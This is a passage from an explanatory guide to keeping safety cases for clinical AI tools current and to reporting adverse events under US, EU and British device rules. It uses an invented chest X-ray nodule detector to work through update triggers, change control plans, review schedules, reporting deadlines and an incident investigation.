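*A changed workflow* is the easiest trigger to overlook because the tool itself has not changed. The hospital might send its night-time X-rays to an outside company whose viewer shows the marks immediately. Goal 4 would then be false at night, even though every test result in the safety case would still be correct. The manager who arranges the contract may never have seen the safety case, so the hospital's purchasing and IT approval forms should include a question about whether a change affects any system that has one.

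*A breached threshold* can trigger an update only if someone has set the threshold beforehand. The British regulations require the manufacturer's surveillance plan to include indicators and threshold values for reassessing the risk analysis, along with a statistical method for recognising a significant increase in incidents. The hospital also needs its own thresholds. Its quarterly limit of 16 unmarked nodules would produce a false alarm about once every six years, which is rare enough for the hospital to treat every breach as a possible fault.

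The regulations also require manufacturers to collect information about similar devices. If a competitor's nodule tool failed on images from one make of portable machine, the invented hospital would have reason to test its own tool on that machine. Incidents involving patients can also trigger an update.

Small losses in performance can add up over successive updates. Suppose the hospital accepts any release that lowers sensitivity by no more than half a percentage point. Eight releases could each meet this rule and together reduce sensitivity from 90% to 86%, leaving another 16 nodules a year unmarked. The hospital should compare each release with the version in the approved safety case as well as with the previous release.

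### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device generally has to make a new submission to the FDA, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This is slow for a manufacturer that wants to retrain its product every few months. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer instead describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time.

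The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. It issued final guidance in December 2024. The types of change it considers suitable, and the parts a plan must have, differed little from the earlier draft, as Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*. The main difference was that the title now covered all AI instead of only machine learning. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 edition, recommends that a plan have three parts. For the invented tool, they might work like this:

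1. *Description of the changes.* The manufacturer states that it will retrain the model with more X-rays from portable machines in order to find more nodules on them. The tool will still mark suspected nodules for radiologists who read adult chest X-rays.
2. *Protocol for making and testing them.* The manufacturer specifies how it will collect and label the new X-rays, keep the test images separate, retrain the model and release the update. It also fixes the pass marks. For example, the lower end of the plausible range for sensitivity on portable X-rays must be above 85%, and the number of false marks must not rise. If the new version marks 276 of 300 nodules, its sensitivity is 92%, with a plausible range of about 88% to 95%, so it passes the first test.
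3. *Impact assessment.* The manufacturer weighs the benefits of the change against its risks and explains how the protocol controls those risks. One risk is that a model trained on more portable X-rays will become worse at reading images from fixed machines, so the protocol should include a test for that too.

Under the plan, the manufacturer can release the new version without another submission, but only if it passes every test.

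Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of software with a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. It tells users, including nurses with no specialist ultrasound training, how to move an ultrasound probe to record usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's 2021 action plan on AI highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan but did not list the changes or the pass marks, which a hospital would need to know before relying on an updated version.

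A plan cannot cover a new intended use. If the invented tool's manufacturer wanted the tool to mark signs of tuberculosis as well, the manufacturer would need a new submission. It would generally also need one to make a change that the plan does not describe, or to change the plan itself, such as by lowering a pass mark. The plan also does not cover changes the hospital makes, such as to its night-shift workflow.

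An authorised change should still prompt the hospital to update its safety case. The FDA has agreed to a method and to pass marks, but it has not looked at the hospital's X-ray machines or its radiologists' catch rate. The hospital should ask the manufacturer for the plan, the test results and enough notice to test the new version on its own stored X-rays before going live. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn do not need another assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

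The FDA published its broader draft guidance on AI devices, which covers them from design through monitoring after release, in January 2025, and it was still a draft in October 2026. On 1 October 2026, the agency listed the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months, along with draft guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

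### When another company updates the model

Many products that use generative AI send their requests to a foundation model run by another company, which may change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. According to Covington, the FDA makes clear in its August 2026 discussion paper that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product and cannot substitute the model developer's own test results for that evaluation. The FDA also asks which contract terms and technical controls would help manufacturers detect and respond to these updates.

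The simplest technical control is *version pinning*, in which the product always requests one dated version of the model, so newer releases do not affect it. But pinning only postpones the change, because developers eventually retire old versions. Other parts of the service, such as the filters that block certain requests, may also change while the model is pinned.

The manufacturer's contract with the developer should therefore set a notice period for retiring a version and require the developer to announce changes to any part of the service that can alter an answer. The notice period has to be longer than the time needed for testing. Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice, the manufacturer needs eight weeks to test the replacement, and the hospital then needs four weeks for its own tests. The developer would retire the old version 24 days before the hospital finished testing. The hospital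 would have to choose between a version it had not finished testing and no product, so its contract with the manufacturer should let it stop using the product, and its staff should know how to work without it.

The manufacturer can also look for changes that nobody announced. It could ask the model the same 200 questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If about 5% of answers normally differ by chance, it would expect 10 differences a day, give or take about 3. A day with 25 differences would be strong evidence that something had changed. The manufacturer would then have to repeat its clinical tests, because the count does not show whether the new answers are better or worse.

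Re-testing should focus on the hazards in the log. For a note-taker, this means comparing drafts with recordings again, grading the errors, and reporting results for drug names and allergies separately. A higher score on a general medical exam would not show whether the new model leaves out more allergies.

Arnold & Porter explain that the FDA is considering a range of ways to oversee these changes, from only requiring the manufacturer to document a change in its quality system to requiring the FDA's authorisation beforehand. A predetermined change control plan is one option, but it fits awkwardly because the manufacturer has to describe a change that another company has not yet designed. A plan could still cover a narrower step, such as moving from one dated version to the next if the finished product passes a fixed set of tests.

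The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information in a "master file", which device manufacturers could then refer to in their submissions. This might help the FDA review several products that use the same model. It would be less helpful to hospitals, which could not read the file, and to manufacturers whose model developer chose not to take part.

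### Safety cases linked to live data

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which connect the safety argument directly to monitoring data. The team maintaining the safety case first identifies the claims it is least sure of and links each to something it can measure. It then monitors those measurements, analyses how they affect its confidence in the claims, and responds by changing the system or the argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, uses a similar idea called *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator belongs to a claim in the safety case, and a result outside its limit is evidence that the claim is false.

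For the invented hospital, the software could link Goal 5 to a daily count of X-rays that never reached the tool, and Goal 4 to the times when radiologists complete their first reading and reveal the marks. If radiologists began revealing the marks early on night shifts, Goal 4 would show a warning the next morning instead of at the annual review. This would be valuable in trusts whose clinical safety officers have, on average, less than three days a year for each system.

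The main objection to automatic updates is that they can make an argument look sound after it has weakened. Suppose the software links Goal 3 to the share of known nodules that the tool has marked. As in the earlier table of apparent sensitivity, this figure could still be 94% after the true sensitivity had fallen to 80%. The screen would show Goal 3 as satisfied, and staff who trusted it might check it less carefully than they would an old paper report.

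Newer evidence can also be weaker. The system might replace a sensitivity of 90% measured on 400 nodules with one of 92% measured on the latest 25. With so few nodules, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 75% and 98%. Other parts of the argument have no live measurement. No data feed can show whether the hazard log is complete (Goal 7) or whether any further control is practicable (Goal 6), so these goals could stay green for years even if they were no longer met.

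A reasonable compromise is for the software to mark a goal and those above it as doubtful when a figure crosses its limit, but not to clear the warning itself. Only the clinical safety officer can do that, after recording what the investigation found. The software should also show how much data lies behind each figure, keep a fixed copy of every approved version and list what has changed since the last one. Anyone who changes a limit should have to give a reason, because raising the limit from 16 unmarked nodules to 20 would remove a warning without making patients any safer.

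### A review calendar for the invented tool

The calendar below lists the hospital's fixed reviews and its triggers. The daily and weekly checks could run automatically. If each monthly audit took half a day, each quarterly count one day, each reader test two days and the annual review three, the fixed reviews would take 17 working days a year. Radiologists and IT staff would do much of this work, but few trusts could do this much for every system they use. The risk of missing a cancer justifies the effort, but an appointment reminder service might need only the annual review and the checks before a change.

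| When | What the hospital does | Who leads | Part of the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | Compares the tool's log with the list of all X-rays to find any it did not process | IT team | Goal 5 |
| Every week | Compares the share of X-rays with marks, for each machine, with the usual share | IT team | Early warning for Goal 3 |
| Every month | Audits first readings, including at least one night shift | Lead radiologist | Goal 4 |
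| Every quarter | Counts the nodules left unmarked in the quarter that ended six months earlier, with a separate count for portable machines; investigates if the total is 16 or more | Lead radiologist | Goal 3 |
| Every six months | Repeats the reader test with 40 nodules that the current version misses | Lead radiologist | Catch rate |
| Every year, within a month of receiving the manufacturer's safety update report | Reviews the whole argument and hazard log, looks for new controls and decides whether to keep using the tool | Clinical safety officer, then executives | All goals, especially 6 and 7 |
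| Before a new software version | Runs both versions on the stored X-rays and tests the outage alert; repeats the reader test if the model has changed | Clinical safety officer | Context, Goals 3 and 5, catch rate |
| Before a new site, patient group, machine or workflow | Checks each assumption against the new setting and tests the tool on X-rays from it | Clinical safety officer | Goals 1, 3, 4 and 7 |
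| On the day that a result crosses its limit or a serious incident comes to light | Decides whether to switch the tool off and marks the affected claims as doubtful | Senior person on duty, then clinical safety officer | The affected goal and those above it |
| On notice that a company will retire or replace an underlying model | Agrees test dates with the manufacturer and prepares to work without the tool | Clinical safety officer and IT team | Context, Goals 3 and 5 |
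| One year before the end of the tool's stated lifetime | Chooses a replacement or arranges its own surveillance | Executives | All goals |

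## Which adverse events must be reported, to whom and how fast

When the invented hospital learns of a serious incident, it has to decide the same day whether to switch off the nodule tool. The hospital or the manufacturer may also have to report the incident to a regulator. The time limit depends on the country and how badly the patient was harmed. Regulators combine these reports to find faults too rare for any one hospital to recognise.

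The reporting rules are easier to apply to equipment that visibly breaks, such as an infusion pump that stops, than to software that works as designed but still misses one nodule in ten.

### The United States

*Medical Device Reporting* (Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations) sets out the US rules, which cover deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

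The section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives manufacturers 30 calendar days to send the FDA a medical device report. They must report when they have information that reasonably suggests their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The limit falls to 5 work days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

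The 30 days start when any employee of the manufacturer learns of the event. A support engineer who takes a call from a radiologist can start this period without realising it, so support staff need to know which complaints to pass on. The manufacturer must also include in its report anything it could find out by contacting the hospital or testing the device. For an AI tool, this would normally mean running the same X-ray through the same version of the software.

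The section of Part 803 headed *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply* gives hospitals 10 work days to report a death or serious injury. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who the manufacturer is. They also send the FDA a yearly summary. Part 803 doesn't require hospitals to report malfunctions, and it exempts doctors' offices altogether. Staff can still report problems voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's public reporting programme.

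### The European Union and Great Britain

Article 87 of the EU device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to report *serious incidents* to the national authority. An incident is a malfunction, a deterioration in performance, an undesirable side-effect, inadequate information from the manufacturer or a use error caused by the design. It is serious if it directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat.

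The manufacturer has 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days to report a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. It must report if a causal link to its device is "reasonably possible", without waiting for proof, according to Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87*. If the facts are incomplete, the manufacturer sends an initial report and adds to it later.

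In some cases, the EU threshold for serious harm is lower than the US one. Suppose a false mark from the nodule tool leads to a biopsy, which causes a small collapse of the patient's lung. The patient spends three nights in hospital under observation and recovers without treatment. The EU's guidance on reporting terms counts a hospital stay as serious harm, but this injury may not meet any part of the US definition.

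Great Britain has used the same three time limits since June 2025, when new regulations cut the limit for ordinary serious incidents from 30 days to 15. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* explains that a deterioration is "unanticipated" if the manufacturer's risk analysis does not cover the situation that caused it. If two manufacturers' devices were in use together when an incident happened, each manufacturer must report it. The MHRA tells manufacturers to report if they are in doubt. CMS's *New post-market medical device surveillance regulations take effect in Great Britain* notes that the new regulations do not apply in Northern Ireland, where the EU rules remain in force.

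Hospitals' duties are less uniform. The EU device regulation leaves them largely to national law. Germany, for example, requires hospitals to report suspected serious incidents without delay. In England and Wales, the NHS advises reporting device incidents to the MHRA as soon as possible through its public reporting scheme, Yellow Card, and telling the developer. Scotland has a separate route for NHS facilities. NHS staff in England also record events that harmed a patient, or could have, in a national system called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). An LFPSE entry may not reach the MHRA or the manufacturer, so a device incident needs a Yellow Card report as well.

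| Where | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| US | Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked to hear of sooner | FDA | 5 work days |
| US | Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
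| US | Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| US | Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| US | Importer | Malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| EU and Great Britain | Manufacturer | Serious public health threat | National authority; MHRA in Great Britain | 2 days |
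| EU and Great Britain | Manufacturer | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | National authority; MHRA in Great Britain | 10 days |
| EU and Great Britain | Manufacturer | Other serious incidents | National authority; MHRA in Great Britain | 15 days |
| EU and Great Britain | Manufacturer | Significant increase in incidents | National authority; MHRA in Great Britain | No fixed number of days |
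| EU | Hospital | Depends on national law | Usually the national authority | Depends on national law |
| England and Wales | Hospital | Incident that injured someone or delayed a diagnosis, or nearly did | MHRA (Yellow Card) and developer; LFPSE in England | As soon as possible |
| EU, probably from August 2028 | Manufacturer of a high-risk AI medical device | Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Authority chosen by the member state | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

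### Reporting a trend

An unusual number of missed nodules can show that the tool has become less accurate, even though a single miss may mean little. Article 88 of the EU device regulation therefore requires manufacturers to submit a *trend report* for any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. As in Great Britain, the manufacturer must explain in its surveillance plan how it will recognise such an increase.

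The British rules on trend reports are broader than Article 88, which covers non-serious incidents and expected side-effects. The MHRA also wants the trend report to include serious incidents, even if the manufacturer has already reported each one separately. One of its examples, a diagnostic test that gives significantly more false positives or false negatives than its instructions state, applies directly to AI.

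The manufacturer can see a trend more easily than any single hospital because it can combine results from many hospitals. A hospital that counts 13 unmarked nodules in a quarter instead of the expected 10 has no reason to worry. But if ten hospitals each count 13, the total is 130 instead of 100, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

The manufacturer can do this calculation only if hospitals send it their counts, including the nodules that radiologists found without the tool's help. No general rule requires hospitals to share these counts, so the manufacturer should make sharing them a term of the contract.

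Part 803 has no equivalent duty to report trends. However, if a US manufacturer's trend analysis shows that urgent action is needed, the 5-day limit applies.

### The AI Act's narrower duty

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, but paragraph 10 limits this duty for medical devices. Under the Act, device manufacturers report only breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. They still report injuries under the device regulation, so they don't have to report the same injury twice.

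The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would narrow the duty further, to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. Its examples come from recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. A medical equivalent might be a tool that finds 90% of nodules in men but only 70% in women because its developers trained it mostly on men's X-rays. A single missed nodule would not qualify. The Commission appears not to have published a final version.

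Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed until 2 August 2028 the rules that class medical devices as high-risk. As of December 2026, device manufacturers therefore appear to have nothing to report under Article 73. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same 2028 date for AI in regulated products.

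A system on sale before that date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 with or without such changes.

The duty may disappear before it takes effect. The July amendment removed machinery from the group of products that the full AI Act covers but left medical devices there. The Commission's proposed revision of the device regulation would remove them too, according to Medical Device Network. Under the Commission's draft guidance, Article 73 does not apply to the group that devices would join. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects legislators to settle the overlap between the two laws mainly through this revision. The revision was still a proposal in early December 2026, so manufacturers should plan for the 2028 date.

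### A miss within the stated error rate

The manufacturer of the invented tool states that the tool marks 90% of nodules. When the tool misses one, it may be performing as described, so the manufacturer could argue that there is nothing to report.

In the United States, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim in the labelling, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. One missed nodule is consistent with a claimed detection rate of 90%, which supports a manufacturer who says the tool did not malfunction. But the tool's purpose is to mark nodules, so any miss could count as a failure to perform as intended. Part 803 has no special rule for software with a stated error rate.

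Whether a miss counts as a malfunction matters only when the patient was not seriously harmed. If a miss may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must report it whether or not the tool malfunctioned.

European law is harder to interpret, because an event must meet the definition of an incident before it can count as a serious one. The EU's regulation on laboratory tests, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), exempts "expected erroneous results" that the manufacturer has documented and quantified, and requires trend reports for them instead. This exemption could cover the Paige Prostate Suite, since software that analyses tissue samples counts as a laboratory test. A chest X-ray tool comes under the device regulation. That regulation exempts only expected side-effects, according to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*.

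This difference supports two opposite conclusions. Legislators may have exempted wrong laboratory results because they would otherwise be incidents. If so, the manufacturer of an X-ray tool, which has no such exemption, must report every miss that led or might have led to serious harm. Alternatively, a device that performs as its manufacturer stated has not malfunctioned or deteriorated, so its errors are not incidents and need no exemption.

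Official guidance does not settle whether manufacturers must report each miss that falls within a device's stated error rate. The MHRA's criteria for reporting are that an event occurred, the device is suspected of contributing to it, and it led or might have led to serious harm. A miss within the stated rate can meet all three. But the MHRA's example of a trend, more false negatives than the instructions state, suggests that it expects manufacturers to track ordinary misses as a group. The European Commission's draft defines a malfunction partly as performance below the stated level, but it also lists "misclassifications" as examples of incidents or malfunctions.

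The tool leaves 40 nodules a year unmarked at the invented hospital, so reporting every miss at 100 such hospitals would produce 4,000 reports a year, or about 11 a day. The regulator would learn from most of them only that a tool with 90% sensitivity misses 10% of nodules. A sensible policy is to report a miss individually if it may have contributed to serious harm, and to count the rest and report any significant increase. In Great Britain, a manufacturer that already knows the cause of a group of similar incidents can also ask the MHRA to accept one periodic summary of them.

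This policy depends on how precisely the manufacturer states the error rate. If the instructions say the tool finds 90% of nodules across all X-rays, but it finds only 75% on images from portable machines, a miss on a portable image still appears to fall within the stated rate. Separate figures for each type of machine make a fault much easier to recognise, although they also give the manufacturer more claims to meet.

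### An error that a clinician corrected

Suppose the tool leaves a nodule unmarked, but the radiologist sees it and orders a CT scan, so nobody is harmed. In the EU and Great Britain, the miss may still be a serious incident, because the definition includes incidents that *might have led* to serious harm.

The MHRA expects manufacturers to report an incident that could have caused serious harm, even if a user's check before using the device prevented the harm and the instructions required that check. By the same logic, the manufacturer of the invented tool would have to report a fault even though its instructions require a radiologist to read every X-ray.

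The comparison is not exact, though. A nurse who checks an infusion pump before connecting it hopes to find nothing wrong, whereas a radiologist using the nodule tool is supposed to find some nodules it missed, because the manufacturer designed it to assist a reader and never promised it would find them all. If radiologists catch half of the 40 unmarked nodules, they correct the tool 20 times a year in normal use.

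A more useful test is whether the software did something it should never do. If it attached one patient's marks to another patient's X-ray, the manufacturer should report the fault even if a radiologist noticed immediately, because a less attentive radiologist could have sent a patient with cancer home. If the software made an ordinary miss and a radiologist corrected it, the manufacturer should instead include the miss in the counts used to detect trends.

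The US test leads to much the same result. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be *likely* to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. This is narrower than "might have led", but a fault that mixes up patients would probably meet it. The American hospital has no duty to report, because nobody was seriously hurt, and the manufacturer may never learn of the fault unless the hospital reports it voluntarily. A button in the viewer that sends a comment to the manufacturer and the hospital's safety team would help, as long as someone reads the comments.

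### Indirect harm from a delayed diagnosis

Harm from diagnostic software is usually indirect. A clinician acts on a wrong result, and the patient gets the wrong treatment or none. The MHRA has separate guidance for software, *Reporting adverse incidents involving Software as a Medical Device*, which covers events that may cause such harm. According to AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, the MHRA guidance treats indirect harm as the most probable outcome of a software incident. Examples include misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis, and delayed or inappropriate treatment.

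A manufacturer that reported only errors in its algorithm would miss adverse events with other causes. The NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for software as a medical device* gives the examples of antivirus software that makes a medical program malfunction and a cyberattack that corrupts patient data and delays a diagnosis. In another example, a woman enters a wrong value in a contraception app, relies on the result and becomes pregnant.

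When a cancer diagnosis is delayed, it is hardest to establish whether the delay changed the outcome. Some cancers grow so fast that an earlier scan would not have saved the patient, and others grow so slowly that a ten-month delay has no effect. The legal tests for reporting are deliberately weak. The US uses "may have caused or contributed", the EU uses "reasonably possible" and Great Britain uses "suspected", so manufacturers can report first and investigate afterwards.

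The Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act is stricter, counting an AI error as a cause only if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In one of its examples, which is close to the invented tool, a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Injuries from medical devices fall outside Article 73, so this test should not stop a device manufacturer from reporting such a case under the device regulation.

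Manufacturers may have to report an injury even if they attribute it to misuse, such as a radiologist looking only at the marks and skipping the full reading. In the United States, user error is one of the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so the manufacturer still has to report. In Great Britain, the manufacturer must report a use error if the design or instructions did not enable people to use the device safely, and must consider whether a better design would reduce the risk. A viewer that displays the marks as soon as the X-ray opens encourages radiologists to skip the full reading, so the design is a plausible cause.

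The draft AI Act guidance excludes harm caused by users' "unexpected errors" from reporting. Automation bias is so well documented that a manufacturer would struggle to argue that errors caused by it were unexpected.

### One missed nodule under three sets of rules

Suppose a patient has a chest X-ray in January 2026. The tool leaves a nodule unmarked, and the radiologist reports the X-ray as clear. The patient comes back in November with lung cancer that surgery can no longer cure. On Monday 2 November, a radiologist looks at the January image again and sees the nodule.

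The missing mark may have made the radiologist less careful, and that possibility is enough to start the reporting process.

In the United States, the hospital has 10 work days from 2 November, not counting weekends and Veterans Day, so it must inform the manufacturer by 17 November. To simplify the comparison, suppose the manufacturer learns of the case on 17 November in all three places. The manufacturer's risk analysis already lists the miss as a known hazard, so it is not "unanticipated".

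| Where | What the hospital does | Manufacturer's deadline if the patient is alive | Manufacturer's deadline if the patient has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tells the manufacturer by 17 November, and also the FDA if the patient has died | 17 December | 17 December |
| Germany | Reports to the federal regulator without delay | 2 December | 27 November |
| England | Sends a Yellow Card report, tells the manufacturer and records the event in LFPSE | 2 December | 27 November |

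If the patient is alive, the FDA may not hear of the case until 45 days after the American hospital noticed the nodule. The German and British regulators could hear from the hospital itself within a day or two, but in England this depends on someone choosing to fill in the form.

The American manufacturer clearly has to report, because the tool may have contributed to a serious injury. Reporting would also be the better decision in Germany and England, although the manufacturer could argue there that a miss within the stated rate is not an incident. The patient has suffered serious harm, the law is unclear, and the MHRA advises reporting in doubtful cases.

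The deadline could be shorter if the investigation found a different cause. Suppose an update to the viewer had started cutting off the bottom of each X-ray before the tool received it, and the risk analysis had not covered this. The harm would be unanticipated, and the limit in Germany and England would fall to 10 days. If the fault affected many hospitals and needed urgent action, it could be a serious public health threat with a limit of 2 days. In the United States, the 5-day limit would probably apply. A manufacturer that waited until the end of its investigation to decide which limit applied could easily miss all of them.

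None of the three manufacturers would report this case under the AI Act. The Act does not apply in the United States or England, and in Germany the manufacturer must report a single missed nodule as an injury under the device regulation.

### Software that is not a medical device

An AI note-taker that only transcribes and summarises is not a medical device in Great Britain. If it leaves a penicillin allergy out of a letter and the patient has a severe reaction, the manufacturer does not have to report this to the MHRA as a serious incident. If the manufacturer had advertised the product as a guide to diagnosis, it would have to report the incident within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient died.

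An English hospital can still record the allergy case in LFPSE and in the safety incident log it keeps under DCB0160. It should also tell the supplier, whose log under DCB0129 should cover the product. A nurse who finds the error may not know whether the note-taker is a device, so the hospital should have a single internal form for all software and let the clinical safety officer decide where each report goes. If the officer isn't sure either, a Yellow Card report takes little effort, and the MHRA can decide whether the product is a device.

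In the United States, Part 803 does not apply to software outside the legal definition of a device. Hospitals can report to ECRI's network or to a *patient safety organisation*, which collects and analyses incident reports under a federal law that keeps them confidential. This confidentiality encourages hospitals to be frank, but it can also prevent other hospitals that use the same product from learning about a fault. Some states also require hospitals to report certain serious events, whatever the cause.

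The AI Act will fill part of this gap in the EU. It separately classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that prioritise patients in an emergency. If such a system is not a medical device, Article 73's limit for devices does not apply, and its provider will have to report serious harm to health within 15 days and a death within 10. The high-risk rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. Hospitals will have to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the European Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours. A note-taker that only transcribes would normally fall outside these uses, so hospitals would still depend on their contracts and on national incident systems.

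### Investigating the event and warning other users

Once a manufacturer has reported an incident, Article 89 of the EU device regulation requires it to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take any corrective action needed. In Great Britain, the final report has no fixed deadline, but the manufacturer must answer the MHRA's requests for information within three working days. If the MHRA forwards a Yellow Card report that the manufacturer considers not reportable, the manufacturer must explain why, and the MHRA can overrule it.

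The manufacturer must also inform the regulator before it alters the device in a way that could affect the investigation, such as by taking apart a broken pump. Software is easier to alter by accident, because a routine update can replace the version that missed the nodule. The Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act lists software updates, overwritten training data and changes to log files as alterations that could affect an investigation, and device manufacturers should treat them the same way. If the current version is dangerous, the hospital can switch it off immediately while the manufacturer keeps an exact copy with its settings and logs.

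A *field safety corrective action* is an action to reduce a serious risk from devices already in use. It can be a software update as well as a recall, so a manufacturer that fixes a dangerous fault through the cloud must report the fix. US manufacturers have a separate duty to notify the FDA of certain corrections and recalls, as RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains. A US recall does not always require hospitals to stop using the product or return it.

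In Great Britain, the manufacturer sends the MHRA a draft of its warning to customers, called a *field safety notice*. If the MHRA doesn't reply within five days, the manufacturer sends the notice to customers. It need not wait if the danger is urgent. It must then check that users have acted on the warning. The MHRA does not accept a read receipt or proof of delivery as evidence, so the invented hospital needs a named person who receives these notices, makes sure the night shift knows about them and tells the manufacturer what the hospital has done.

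## How an incident changes the safety case

After reporting an incident to a regulator, the hospital and the manufacturer still have to find out which part of the safety case's argument was wrong, correct it and tell everyone else who relies on the argument.

Suppose the invented hospital replaces an X-ray machine that takes 10,000 of its 40,000 chest X-rays a year. Over the next six weeks, radiologists report three nodules that the tool left unmarked on images from the new machine. They saw the nodules themselves and sent all three patients for CT scans, so nobody has been harmed yet.

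### Containing the problem

The hospital has to decide the same day whether three misses are more than chance. The new machine should image about 12 patients with a nodule in six weeks. If the tool marked 90% of the nodules and radiologists caught half of the rest, they would notice an unmarked nodule about once every 10 weeks. They would notice three or more in six weeks about 2% of the time. The hospital has the equivalent of four such machines, so chance alone would produce a cluster like this on one of them about three times in four years. But this cluster came right after the machine was replaced, which makes a fault more likely.

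If radiologists catch only half of the unmarked nodules, they have probably missed about three more. The tool would then have left 6 of 12 nodules unmarked. At that rate, radiologists would miss 25 of every 100 nodules with the tool, compared with 20 without it. On this rough estimate, patients scanned on the new machine are better off without the tool, so the hospital switches it off for that machine and leaves it on for the others.

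Switching the tool off for the new machine would not bring the miss rate back down to the 5 nodules in 100 that radiologists missed when using the tool on the old machine. The hospital therefore has a second radiologist read the new machine's X-rays, about 27 a day. If the second reader finds 80% of the nodules the first one misses, about 4 in 100 go unnoticed. A radiologist also re-reads the roughly 1,150 X-rays taken since the machine was replaced and finds two patients who went home with a missed nodule. Both get a CT scan within weeks instead of months later.

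The English standards give little guidance on whether to suspend a system. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 5* (2025) describes their requirements on incidents as relatively light and mostly about logging problems and checking whether the safety case is still valid. Organisations must resolve incidents "in a timely manner", a phrase Safehand would replace with a timescale proportionate to the clinical risk.

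The hospital therefore needs its own rule. A sensible one is to suspend the tool for any group of patients who would do better without it, and for everyone if nobody can tell which patients the fault affects.

### Recording the incident and deciding whether to report it

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, lists what frontline staff should record. The list includes the clinical facts, the outcome, the tool's output, what output would have been safe, what the user did and how someone noticed the problem. Clinicians should be able to start a technical investigation and help preserve the evidence, but they should not have to carry out the investigation themselves.

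The log should also include problems that have not hurt anyone. In *Clinical Safety Fundamentals*, Pavard (2025) recommends recording near misses and the workarounds staff invent when a system is awkward to use. If radiologists had begun to ignore the tool on the new machine, recording that workaround could have revealed the fault sooner. NHS guidance gives a pattern of incorrect diagnoses after a device change as an example of a concern for the hospital's DCB0160 incident process.

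Three misses on one new machine suggest a fault, so the hospital sends a Yellow Card report, informs the manufacturer and records the misses in LFPSE without waiting to learn the cause. If the misses were unrelated, they would normally go into the counts used to detect trends. NHS England also advises telling the responsible commissioner, the body that arranges and pays for the service. The manufacturer may have to meet the shorter deadline for unanticipated harm if its risk analysis did not cover images like these.

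### Finding the cause

The investigators first recover the exact images the tool received, its output, the software version and the X-ray machine's settings. A detailed log of every run would supply most of this. If a patient has died, the MHRA expects the manufacturer to try to find out whether a coroner or the police are interested before doing anything that could alter the evidence.

They then run the same three images through the same version of the tool. If it marked the nodules this time, they would look for a fault in the connections between the machine, the tool and the viewer. But it leaves all three unmarked again, so the cause must be in the images or the model.

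Next, they change one thing at a time. The new machine smooths each image to make it less grainy, which also blurs the edges of small nodules. It also keeps unsmoothed copies, and the tool marks all three nodules on those. Three images are too few to measure the effect, so the manufacturer applies the same smoothing to 200 stored X-rays with nodules, of which the tool had marked 180. The tool marks 140 of the smoothed versions, or 70%, with a plausible range of 63% to 76%.

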